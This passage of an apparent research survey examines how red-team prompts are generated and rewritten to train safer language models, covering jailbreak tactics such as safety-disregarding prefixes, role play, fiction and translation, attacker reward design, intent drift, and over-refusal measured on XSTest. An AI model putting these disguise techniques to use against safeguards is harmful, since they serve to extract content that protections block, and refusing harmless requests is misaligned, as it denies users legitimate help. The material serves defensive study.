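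The researchers then paired the original prompts with the revised answers and used supervised fine-tuning to train a new model on them. The data contained 182,831 red-team prompts and about 731,000 revised answers. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts (23%), and a language model wrote the other 140,335 after seeing examples. The prompts included partial conversations, so the model could also learn how to respond later in an attack.

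The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions raised harmlessness scores further, but helpfulness scores fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Skipping them made little difference for large models, so most of the benefit seems to come from the instruction to rewrite.

#### Preference labels from a model

Bai and colleagues also used a model to replace the people who had compared answers for harmfulness. The newly trained assistant wrote two answers to each of the 182,831 prompts, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a randomly selected principle. The researchers trained a scorer on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used the scorer to guide reinforcement learning.

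The labels were probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other, so a close call counted for less than a clear one. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it put nearly all the probability on one answer every time, and the assistant learned to give more extreme replies. Keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60% reduced this problem.

For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues added 491,142 machine-written red-team prompts, which lowered the human-written share to about 6%. If the human prompts served as examples for generating the machine-written ones, they mattered more than their share of the total, but the researchers don't specify which examples they used.

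The method depends on the model's ability to detect harm in its own answers. If the model lacks the information that a piece of advice is dangerous, neither the critique nor the comparison is likely to catch it. The scorer can also reward style. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, after too much training the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to red-team prompts.

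#### Revising the middle of a conversation

In a long attack, the model may make its first mistake well before it gives a harmful answer. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, therefore revised replies from the middle of conversations too. They started with questions from BeaverTails and had a program attack Llama 3 8B, trying many possible continuations of each conversation. They then calculated how risky each turn was:

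risk = attacks through this turn that succeeded ÷ all attacks through this turn

If ten attempted attacks passed through a turn and six succeeded, the turn's risk would be 0.6. The researchers selected turns whose risk exceeded a chosen threshold, as well as the final turns of successful attacks. They had the model rewrite its reply at each of these turns to be safer. They then applied the DPO loss to the original and rewritten replies, with the conversation up to that point as the prompt.

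Yan and colleagues could therefore train the model to be careful before the attacker makes the harmful request. In the birthday message example, the risky turn might be the request to mention Tom's new phone number. A suitable reply could add the number and suggest that the grandmother call Tom's old one to check.

The program's weakness is that it counts only conversations with an attacker. Most people who want to tell their grandmother about a new phone number are not planning a fraud, but their conversations don't affect the risk figure. A high-risk turn can therefore be an ordinary request, and if the rewritten reply is a refusal, the model learns to refuse that request.

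## How are plain prompts rewritten into harder ones?

Researchers take an existing harmful request, called a seed prompt, and disguise it. They may add a fixed piece of text, have a language model apply tricks people have already used, or train a model to find its own disguises. Some researchers generate new prompts without a seed. Prompts from the best methods succeed most of the time, even against models that refuse nearly all plain requests. But some alterations make a request less likely to work or change what it asks for.

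### Why plain prompts are not enough

Plain prompts can make a test misleading, as the DeepSeek-V4-Pro results showed. They can also be nearly useless for reinforcement learning methods that compare a model's replies with each other.

CHASE uses a method of this kind, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a scorer gives each one a reward, and a formula converts the rewards into "advantages":

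advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the scorer gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer, and the model writes six refusals and two harmful answers. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each refusal then has an advantage of 0.58 and each harmful answer has an advantage of −1.73, so training pushes the model towards refusing.

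If all eight replies are refusals, the average is 1 and the top of the fraction is

1 − 1 = 0

for every reply. The model learns nothing from that prompt. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

If the model refuses with probability p, the chance that all eight rewards are equal is

p^8 + (1 − p)^8

When p is 0.99, this is 92%, so most of the computing spent on the prompt is wasted. When p is 0.5, it is less than 1%. The most useful prompts are therefore those the model refuses only some of the time.

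Markasserithodi and colleagues trained their defending model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 800 original requests that it already refused and about 800 rewrites that it had answered. Their scorer gave harmful answers 0 and refusals between 0.55 and 1, depending on how well they explained the reason for refusing and pointed the user towards something constructive. Training on the original requests could therefore improve the model's refusals, and training on the rewrites could make it refuse in more situations.

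The rewrites had the opposite problem. Nearly every reply was a harmful answer, so most groups contained only zeros. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that both sets gave almost no training signal, although the quality scores should still have separated good refusals of the original requests from poor ones. The hardest possible prompts are therefore not ideal for this kind of training.

### Adding fixed text

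The simplest way to alter prompts is to apply the same few changes to all of them. For ALERT, Tedeschi and colleagues made about 30,000 altered prompts in four ways:

- **Suffix:** the harmful request comes at the end of a harmless prompt.
- **Prefix:** text before the request tells the model to disregard its safety rules.
- **Changed words:** a program removes, swaps or replaces a few words.
- **Jailbreak wrapping:** the prompt combines several tricks with role play.

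The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies for five of the ten models, with the plain prompts for comparison.

| Model | Plain | Suffix | Prefix | Changed words | Jailbreak wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.05 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 2.49 | 14.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.66 | 7.56 |
| Mixtral | 1.78 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 1.37 | 14.64 |
| Mistral | 24.55 | 15.25 | 49.29 | 8.65 | 6.01 |
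| Zephyr | 22.14 | 11.76 | 43.54 | 16.05 | 52.26 |

Altered prompts often did worse than plain ones. Across ten models and four alterations, they had the higher success rate in only 15 of 40 comparisons. Prompts with suffixes succeeded less often than plain ones on every model, likely because a model can respond to the harmless part of the prompt and ignore the rest. Changing words may fail because a garbled request is harder to understand.

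Jailbreak wrapping succeeded more often than plain prompts on eight of the ten models, but on Mistral it succeeded only a quarter as often. The same wrapping worked more than half the time on Zephyr, a version of Mistral with further training, so Mistral's size or basic design can't explain the low rate. Prefixes worked well on both models. An alteration that looks weak on one model may therefore be very effective on a closely related one.

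These comparisons are approximate because the two pools of prompts differ. There are about 15,000 plain prompts and about 7,000 for each alteration. The altered prompts may cover a different mix of topics, which could change the success rate even if the alteration had no effect.

For GPT-3.5, a different mix of categories is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Its 14.10% rate with jailbreak wrapping is higher than its plain-prompt rate in 31 of ALERT's 32 categories. The exception is cannabis, so the pool would have to consist largely of cannabis prompts. The cause of the fall on Mistral is less certain, since Mistral gave almost no unsafe replies to plain prompts in several categories. Sending each request both with and without the alteration would separate the effect of the alteration from that of the mix.

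### Reusing tricks from real conversations

Altering every prompt in the same way gives a model only one disguise to learn. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), a study led from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, collected thousands of disguises from the chatbot conversations of people who had not been asked to attack a model.

The researchers searched two public collections of chats for messages where OpenAI's moderation service had flagged either the message or the reply. They sent the messages to a model with light safety training and kept those whose answers Llama Guard classified as harmful. This left about 16,850 messages.

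The researchers read about 200 of these messages and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated each message into the plain request and the tactics used to disguise it, and defined any tactic that was not on the list. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers reduced to 5,688 distinct tactics by merging those with similar definitions. Some had received little attention before, such as hiding the request in humour or putting a content warning in front of it.

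The average message contained about six tactics, compared with fewer than two in a sample of 500 prompts from Anthropic's public safety data. Some of this gap arises because the researchers kept only chat messages that had got past a model's safety training. Still, the gap suggests that training on the older data would expose a model to few elaborate disguises.

#### Recombining the tactics

To make a new attack, the researchers' program chooses several tactics at random and has a language model rewrite a plain request using them. One classifier then discards rewrites that have gone off topic, and another discards those that are no longer risky. If either classifier discards a rewrite, the program makes a new one.

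In a test on Vicuna, the program eventually found a successful attack for 95.1% of requests, with or without these checks. The checks reduced the average number of tries from 3.64 to 2.46, because the program wasted fewer tries on rewrites that had little chance of working.

The researchers also compared WildTeaming with PAIR, an automated attack in which a language model keeps revising its prompt after seeing the target's replies. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming found a successful attack for 79.9% of 159 requests and PAIR for 78.6%. WildTeaming was better at finding several different attacks on the same request. The researchers measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five different successful attacks within 30 tries, and the five rates averaged 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR.

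That average matters for training data. A method that always found one attack but never a second would have an ordinary success rate of 100% but an average of only 20%. A developer who used that method would learn about one weakness per request and might leave the others open.

#### The WildJailbreak dataset

The researchers used the method to build WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. It has four parts.

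| Part | Examples | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | A direct harmful request | A detailed refusal |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | A harmless request that resembles a harmful one or concerns a sensitive topic | Help |
| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | A harmful request rewritten with two to seven tactics | The refusal written for the plain version |
| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | A harmless request rewritten in the same way | Help |

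The harmless prompts are included to prevent over-refusal. One plain example is a question about how to eliminate the risk of bacteria when preparing raw sushi. The disguised ones are included because a model trained on the tactics only in harmful requests could learn to refuse any prompt that contains them.

People contributed to this dataset only the tactics, which came from real chats where users had found ways to get what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote them, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

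The disguised harmful data depends heavily on the off-topic and low-risk checks because each rewrite is paired with the same refusal as its plain version. If a rewrite has become harmless and the checks miss it, the model learns to refuse a harmless request.

### When a rewrite changes the request

Intent drift occurs when a rewritten prompt loses the harmful aim of the seed prompt. For example, a request for instructions on stealing a car might become a question about how car alarms work. The model will probably answer the question, but its answer doesn't show that it would help a thief.

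In *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025) measured how drift grows as a rewriter gets more freedom. They started with short opening messages from Anthropic's 2022 attacks. Their method, DART, converts a message into an embedding, changes the embedding by a limited amount, and turns the result back into text. It uses reinforcement learning to find the changes most likely to get a toxic reply.

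For each setting, the researchers checked 100 of the toxic replies by hand to see whether they were still relevant to the original message. The table gives the results for Vicuna. The last column is the product of the other two percentages, which assumes the checked replies were typical.

| Change allowed | Toxic replies | Of these, still related to the original | Toxic and related |
|---|---|---|---|
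| None | 1.58% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Small | 2.49% | 98% | 2.4% |
| Medium | 3.88% | 82% | 3.2% |
| Large | 43.2% | 53% | 22.9% |

Without the check, the largest changes seem to have made the prompts 27 times as successful. The figure falls to about 14 times when only related replies are counted, because nearly half of the apparent successes were unrelated replies.

The method had a similar success rate when the researchers applied it to harmless instructions. Large changes raised the share of toxic replies from 0% to 45.1%, but only 28% of the toxic replies were related to the original instruction. These instructions had no harmful aim to disguise, so the rewriter was adding harm. A toxic reply is also different from help with a crime, so these percentages are weak evidence about requests for dangerous instructions.

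Several other rewriting methods in the same study did worse than leaving the messages unchanged. One was a paraphrasing model that Nöther and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, limiting how much its paraphrases could differ from the original messages. Across its three settings, it got toxic replies from Vicuna between 0.85% and 1.37% of the time, compared with 1.58% for the unchanged messages.

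#### Drift that hides a weakness

Drift can also make an attack look less successful than it is. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to write attacks for any goal described in ordinary language. A large language model turned each goal into specific examples and suggested ways to disguise them. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then used the examples and suggestions to write attacks, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when they worked.

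The average success rate rose from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on six new goals, such as getting a model to write code that relies on software packages that don't exist. A language model judged success on the familiar goals, while programs that look for specific features in the reply judged it on the new ones.

For some of the new goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the large model had changed the details of these goals while preparing the material, so the attacks pursued different goals from the ones the programs checked for. These zeros don't show that the target model was safe, because nobody had properly tested it on the original goals.

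Drift can therefore raise or lower the measured success rate, depending on the judge. A judge that checks only for a refusal, or for any toxic text, will count many drifted attacks as successes, while one that checks for the original goal will count them as failures.

### Rewarding a rewriter for keeping the aim

CHASE builds a check for intent drift into the training of its rewriter, the open model Hermes 4 14B. Its instructions are to produce one rewrite that keeps the original aim, and they include no jailbreak examples or advice on disguising a request. For each seed, the rewriter writes eight versions, sends them to the target, and learns from the differences in their rewards.

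The reward is the product of two scores:

reward = bypass score × intent score

The bypass score closely resembles StrongREJECT:

bypass score = (1 − r)(s + c) / 2

The symbols mean the same as before, except that s and c now range from 0 to 1. For the intent score, a separate model rates from 0 to 1 how fully the reply satisfies the original request. Judging the reply against the original request rather than the rewrite exposes drift.

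The car example shows why Markasserithodi and colleagues multiplied the scores. The question about alarms might get a clear and detailed reply that is no use to a thief. Another rewrite might keep the original prompt's aim and get a partial answer.

| Rewrite | Bypass score | Intent score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about alarms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Keeps the aim | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

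The reward is the product of the two scores, so a high score on one measure can't make up for a score near zero on the other. The faithful rewrite therefore gets more than twice the reward of the question about alarms. If the reward were the sum of the scores, training would favour the question about alarms.

This works only if the intent score is accurate. Three of the researchers rated 100 replies by hand, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their average rating. The judge's average error was 0.169, presumably on the scale from 0 to 1. With an error of that size, the judge could give the reply about alarms in the example 0.27 for intent. Its reward would then be 0.24, more than the faithful rewrite earned.

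#### What the rewriter learned

The rewriter learned to use fictional stories, assigned characters, hypothetical situations and academic settings. Since its instructions contained no examples, Markasserithodi and colleagues think it discovered these strategies through training. But Hermes 4's original training data probably included text about jailbreaks, so the rewriter may only have learned which known tricks to use.

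The researchers then repeated the cycle twice, training the defender against the rewriter and the rewriter against the new defender. Over the three rounds, the rewriter's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but its average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. More attacks got an answer, but the answers became vaguer and less convincing. Judged by the raw rate alone, the defender would have seemed to be getting worse.

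#### Adding the scores instead

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, trained a rewriter with a reward that adds its parts together. In simplified form, it is

reward = success against several models + bonus for keeping the meaning − penalty for repetition

A rewrite that drifts from the original prompt loses the bonus but still gets any reward for success. The evaluating model checks whether the reply is unsafe, so a rewrite that has become harmless should score low. One that has switched to a different, easier kind of harm could still score well, depending on the size of the bonus.

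With this reward, the largest version of the rewriter increased its success rate against Qwen3-8B from 21.84% to 67.75% over 16 rounds of training. Neither study compared a sum with a product while keeping everything else equal, so the argument for multiplying rests mainly on the arithmetic.

The penalty for repetition discourages the rewriter from exploiting its reward by using one successful disguise for every request. To test this, Tan and colleagues removed the penalty, stopped training the defender and evaluator alongside the rewriter, or did both. They scored the variety of 1,000 prompts from each version, with higher scores indicating more varied wording and meaning.

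| Other models also in training? | Repetition penalty? | Variety | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The rewriter with neither safeguard produced almost the same disguise every time. It had the highest success rate against Nemotron, the weaker target, but almost never succeeded against Llama. A developer who looked only at success against Nemotron would have chosen this rewriter, even though a model learned the least from its prompts. Training alongside an improving defender increased variety the most, probably because the defender learned to resist each disguise and the rewriter had to find others.

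### Generating prompts without seeds

Diao and colleagues argue that prompts rewritten from seed prompts stay too close to them in meaning, and that most rewriting methods add little to the seeds' success rate on leading models. Their system, AutoRed, replaces seed prompts with descriptions of people, such as an engineer who maintains satellites, and has a language model write risky questions that such a person might ask.

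The system then selects the best questions:

1. The researchers sent 50,000 questions to six small models and scored each question by how many of the six gave an unsafe reply, according to Llama Guard 2.
2. They trained another model, the verifier, to predict this score from the question alone, which saves sending every new question to all six.
3. They kept new questions with a predicted score of 5 or 6. The 820 with a 6 became AutoRed-Hard, and the 6,342 with a 5 became AutoRed-Medium.
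4. They sent low-scoring questions back to the writing model for improvement.

Of 100,000 questions written with the descriptions of people, 373 got a predicted score of 5 or 6, compared with 26 without the descriptions. Even with them, AutoRed's success rates apply to only a very small selection of the questions it generates.

The same selection affects the results for step 4. In the first round, the writing model revised 50,000 questions that had scored 0, and only 618 of the revisions scored 5 or 6. These succeeded on GPT-4o 61.53% of the time, compared with 6.00% for the originals. This difference doesn't measure the average effect of revising a question, because the researchers tested only the revisions that the verifier rated highly. Revising a failed question is also rewriting, with the failed question as the seed.

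#### Do seeds limit success?

AutoRed's own results contradict the claim that rewriting adds little. The table shows each prompt collection's success rates on three models and its diversity score, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of prompts.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | 81.83% | 43.54% | 83.78% | 0.83 |
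| AutoRed-Medium | 77.67% | 29.19% | 82.36% | 0.80 |
| ReNeLLM | 74.91% | 9.65% | 81.25% | 0.67 |
| CodeChameleon | 11.46% | 3.50% | 86.95% | 0.29 |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.51% | 0.62% | 32.36% | 0.65 |

ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and GPTFuzzer all start from existing prompts or jailbreaks. ReNeLLM rewords a request and places it inside another task, such as completing code. On GPT-4o, its success rate came within three percentage points of AutoRed-Medium's, while the four collections of mostly plain prompts that Diao and colleagues tested had success rates of 3.14% or lower. Rewriting can therefore raise the success rate a great deal, though GPTFuzzer's result shows that it doesn't always.

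The evidence for AutoRed is stronger on consistency across models. ReNeLLM's success rate fell to 9.65% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while AutoRed-Medium's was 29.19%. CodeChameleon did best on DeepSeek-V2 but poorly on the other two models. Part of AutoRed's advantage may come from how it selects questions, since a question that is likely to work on at least five of six models has a good chance of working on a seventh.

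Diao and colleagues also used AutoRed-Hard as a source of seeds for two existing jailbreak methods. Their figures show lower success rates than with ordinary seeds in all four tests, although they write that AutoRed-Hard consistently improved the rates. With CodeChameleon, for instance, success against Vicuna dropped from 68.70% to 41.14%.

#### Do seeds limit diversity?

AutoRed's prompts have higher diversity scores than those of any rewriting method in the comparison. But each AutoRed prompt includes a description of a different person, which raises the score even when the questions are similar. Comparing the questions without the descriptions would be more informative.

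Diao and colleagues also measured how far the prompts had moved from seed prompts, and treated a greater distance as better. That is a doubtful aim for a rewriting method, because a rewrite that has nothing to do with its seed would score very well despite extreme intent drift.

The results from *WILDTEAMING at Scale* suggest that how varied the successful prompts are depends more on the rewriting method than on whether it uses seeds. Three methods attacked Vicuna with the same HarmBench requests, so the requests can't explain the differences between them. The average similarity between successful prompts was 0.53 for both WildTeaming and PAIR. AutoDAN, which starts from existing jailbreaks and repeatedly varies them, produced almost identical prompts, with an average similarity of 0.97.

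#### How harmful are the questions?

Some of AutoRed's prompts are questions an honest person could easily ask. In one from AutoRed-Medium, a dog owner asks which home remedies could replace antibiotics for the dog's infection. In one from AutoRed-Hard, the satellite engineer asks about overlooked security flaws in communication protocols, and GPT-4o's reply pairs the flaws with ways to fix them. If many of the successful prompts are like these, a high success rate may partly reflect a strict definition of harm.

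To check Llama Guard 2 as a judge, the researchers had three experts label 200 AutoRed examples. The model agreed with them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.83 (1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms). But the experts followed Llama Guard's own guidelines, so their agreement doesn't show that the guidelines correctly separate safe from unsafe examples.

Leaving out the seed also makes it harder to judge whether an attack succeeded. CHASE can compare a reply with the original request to see whether the attacker got what was requested. An AutoRed question has no original request, so a judge has to infer what a malicious user would have wanted from it. There may be no good way to infer that for the dog owner's question.

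## Does training on this data make models safer, and at what cost?

Training on rewritten attacks makes models harder to attack, even with methods not used in the training, but many attacks still succeed. In the CHASE experiment, this training lowered the average StrongREJECT score of five unseen attack methods by 43.2%. One of the five, PAIR, still got an answer to at least 85% of requests. The trained model also refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Other experiments largely avoided this problem by including harmless prompts of this kind in the training data.

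### How CHASE trained its model

Markasserithodi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. To help preserve the model's other abilities, they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Training began with reinforcement learning on plain harmful requests and CHASE rewrites, about 800 of each. The model refused none of the rewrites before this stage and 48% after it. It was tested on the same rewrites it had trained on, so the 48% doesn't show how often it would refuse new ones.

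Supervised fine-tuning on refusals of the rewrites then made the model more consistent. The researchers got as many of these refusals as possible from the model itself by sampling its answers with a setting that makes unlikely ones more common. They added the model's refusals of the plain requests, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests from the public data used to train the Alpaca model. They then trained the model on this mixture for one pass.

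The paper describes the mixture both as three equal parts and as one harmful example for every harmless one. These descriptions conflict, because three equal parts would mean two refusals for every helpful answer. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between them, and the choice could affect how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### How well the training carried over

The test used 200 harmful requests, half from BeaverTails and half from JailbreakBench, and five attack methods that were absent from the training. The methods were AutoDAN; PAIR and TAP, which both revise their prompts after seeing the target's replies; PAP, which uses persuasion techniques; and translation of the requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani.

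Markasserithodi and colleagues also repeated both training stages with prompts from PAIR instead of the CHASE rewrites, to test whether the source of the attacks mattered. The table gives StrongREJECT scores averaged over the two sets of requests, where lower is safer.

| Attack | Original model | Trained on CHASE rewrites | Trained on PAIR prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
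| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Training on PAIR prompts lowered the average by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the CHASE rewrites. Most of the 28.6% drop came from PAIR itself, the attack that model had trained against. Excluding PAIR, the average fell by 9% for the PAIR-trained model and 51% for the CHASE-trained one. Training on a single attack method protected strongly against that method but little against the others, even TAP, which works similarly.

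The CHASE-trained model was not trained on the five methods, but it may have been trained on some of the disguises they use. The CHASE rewriter had learned to use fiction and role play, which are common in other jailbreaks too.

#### Where the protection was weak

The trained model refused about 52% of the attacks on average, up from 33%. The score also improved partly because the answers it did give were less useful. On the JailbreakBench requests, for example, the model refused 11% of PAIR's attacks both before and after training, but PAIR's score fell from 0.71 to 0.57.

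Markasserithodi and colleagues think PAIR remained effective because it adapts to refusals, whereas the model was trained on single messages. That can't be the whole explanation, because TAP also adapts and its score fell by half.

They also replayed stored prompts from JailbreakBench. Plain requests never succeeded, nor did prompts that PAIR and another automated method, GCG, had produced against other models. Hand-crafted jailbreaks succeeded 27.8% of the time. PAIR's stored prompts all failed, but it usually got an answer when it attacked the trained model directly, which again shows how misleading replays can be. The two tests define success differently, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

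Translation became more effective on one of the two sets of requests. On JailbreakBench, the model's refusals fell from 92% to 77% and the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The researchers describe the resulting answers as having negligible practical content because 0.115 is a low score. But that average includes the refusals, which all score zero. Among the answers that were not refusals, the average is

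0.115 / 0.23 = 0.50

which is the same as before training (0.040 / 0.08). The answers were about as useful as before, and there were nearly three times as many. The PAIR-trained model had a similar rise, so the likely cause is something the two training runs shared, such as examples that were probably all in English.

#### A similar result for AutoRed

Diao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 7,000 general instructions and 2,000 AutoRed prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. The attack success rate on AutoRed-Hard, a separate set of prompts made the same way, fell from 70.37% to 0.37%. Among attacks that the training did not include, ReNeLLM's success rate fell less, from 44.55% to 19.35%, and CodeChameleon's rose slightly, from 2.56% to 3.66%.

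A developer who tested only with AutoRed prompts would have thought the problem was almost solved. The model's score on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of general conversation, fell from 7.2 to 7.0. But MT-Bench is not designed to detect over-refusal. That is a particular risk here because the training taught the model to refuse AutoRed prompts, some of which are questions an honest person might ask.

### What each kind of example contributes

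*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) tested different combinations of four kinds of WildJailbreak examples: plain harmful, plain harmless, rewritten harmful and rewritten harmless. It trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed. The full mixture added 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, 50,000 of each kind.

The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused. The human-written jailbreaks come from the Do Anything Now collection, which was not in any of these training mixtures. The rewritten prompts were new to the model, but they were made with the same method as the training data.

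| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful | Rewritten harmful | Human-written jailbreaks | Rewritten harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain harmful | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Rewritten harmful | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| Rewritten harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Plain and rewritten harmful | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
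| All four | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

Training on plain examples taught the model to refuse plain requests but gave little protection against rewritten ones. Training on rewritten examples stopped almost all rewritten requests from succeeding and helped somewhat with plain ones, so a model needs both kinds of examples.

The harmless examples reduced both unnecessary refusals and successful jailbreaks. Without harmless rewrites, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts in the last column. Adding them to the harmful rewrites also cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0%. One possible reason is that a model trained only on harmful rewrites can learn to refuse anything written in that style, which doesn't help when a jailbreak looks different. Adding harmless prompts in the same style may make its refusals depend more on the request itself. But the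 fuller mixtures may also have contained more safety examples overall, which could explain some of the improvement.

These gains came with little loss of general ability. Compared with the model trained without safety examples, the one trained on all four kinds scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following (74.6% against 75.9%), and higher on MT-Bench (6.29 against 5.84).

#### How many examples are enough?

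In a smaller version of the experiment, with 150,000 general examples, 2,000 safety examples were enough to make a large difference. It took up to 60,000 safety examples to raise the average of two rates, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, above 95%.

Later work suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as the number. *DataRx* (2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 safety examples. The first used only the safety of each example's reference answer, while the second also measured how far the model's own answer fell short of it. For a Mistral model, adding the second measure lowered the average attack success rate from 4.67% to 1.76% with one data set, and from 45.36% to 40.22% with another.

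*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example could restore the safety of models damaged by harmful fine-tuning. More examples brought diminishing benefits and made the models less useful. But these models had already learned to refuse before the damage, so the result doesn't mean one example could teach an untrained model to be safe.

### Refusing harmless requests

The CHASE-trained model refused none of 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca. This suggests that it still answers everyday requests, but the test requests came from the same source as the helpful examples in its training.

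The results were much worse on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look unsafe. A typical prompt of this kind might ask how to kill a computer program. The model answered only 44.4% of them, with large differences by topic:

- 96% of questions about public figures' privacy
- 76% of questions about definitions
- 44% of prompts with misleading double meanings
- 24% of prompts with figurative language
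- 16% of questions about fictional characters' privacy
- 8% of prompts set in a harmless context, such as a game

Each type has only 25 prompts, so the 8% is two answers. The model also refused 99% of a matching set of 200 unsafe prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't give the original model's XSTest results, so it isn't clear how much of the over-refusal was new.

Some argue that refusing fictional prompts is an acceptable drawback because so many jailbreaks use fiction. The WildJailbreak results suggest that developers can avoid much of this drawback. The model trained on all four kinds of example refused nearly all the disguised harmful prompts and still answered 98.4% of harmless prompts with similar disguises. Refusing fictional prompts also didn't stop the hand-crafted jailbreaks in the CHASE test, even though the researchers say those jailbreaks used role play.

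The CHASE-trained model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The largest drops were in maths, science and the humanities, while the model largely kept its ability to code and extract information. Over-refusal is unlikely to explain the whole decline, since few maths problems look like jailbreaks. For many users, weaker reasoning could be worse than unnecessary refusals.

#### Harmless prompts in the same disguise

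Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, made harmless look-alikes of harmful prompts part of an automated training system. When training makes a model refuse too many harmless requests, the system pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one that uses the same disguise. For example, it might pair a request for a burglary plan in the form of a film script with a request for a surprise-party plan in the same form.

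Their reinforcement learning also treats the two kinds of prompt differently:

reward for a harmful prompt = S

reward for a harmless prompt = S × C

S is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if not. C is 1 if the answer fully does what the user asked and 0 if it refuses any part. Refusing a harmless request is safe but incomplete, so its reward is

1 × 0 = 0

If the reward were S for every prompt, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

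Zheng and colleagues trained four current models this way or with supervised fine-tuning on similar pairs. Afterwards the models fully answered between 85.6% and 98.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. Two models improved and two got worse by 2.8 percentage points. The researchers used some of the same prompts to choose between versions of the models, so these rates may be slightly too high. They are still far above CHASE's 44.4%, but the models and training methods differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the harmless look-alikes.

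### Single messages or whole conversations?

CHASE and WildJailbreak trained models on single messages. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained two older models, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B, on conversations of up to five turns. A red-team model attacked the target model over three rounds of training, each with 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.

The method judges each reply by what it leads to. At a given turn, the target model writes two alternative replies, a and b. The researchers continue the conversation from each one to the end, then score the two endings for safety and helpfulness. Training reduces the loss

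( (1/η) × [ ln(P_new(a) / P_old(a)) − ln(P_new(b) / P_old(b)) ] − [ R(a) − R(b) ] )²

R(a) and R(b) are the scores of the endings. P_old and P_new are the probabilities of a reply before and after the training step, and η controls how much the model may change. If η is 1 and the endings score 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is zero when the logarithms differ by 0.7. Reply a is then about twice as likely relative to b as it was before the step, because e^0.7 is about 2.

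In the fraudulent birthday message example, the way the conversation ended would teach the model to be more careful when the user asks it to add a new phone number. Training only on the last reply would miss this.

Guo and colleagues compared their method, MTSA, with MART, which also trains a model over repeated rounds of attack but uses single messages. On single-message prompts from BeaverTails, the attack success rate against Zephyr fell from 24.5% to 15.5% with MART and to 11.5% with MTSA. On CoSafe, which tests conversations, it fell from 41.2% to 26.8% with MART and to 18.8% with MTSA. MTSA also reduced the success rates of two unseen conversational attacks, ActorAttack from 43.5% to 12.5% and RedQueen from 57.5% to 19.5%.

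Training on conversations therefore seems to help with single messages too. But MART and MTSA also use different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversations. MTSA used about 20% more tokens than training on the last reply alone, because it had to generate the alternative endings.

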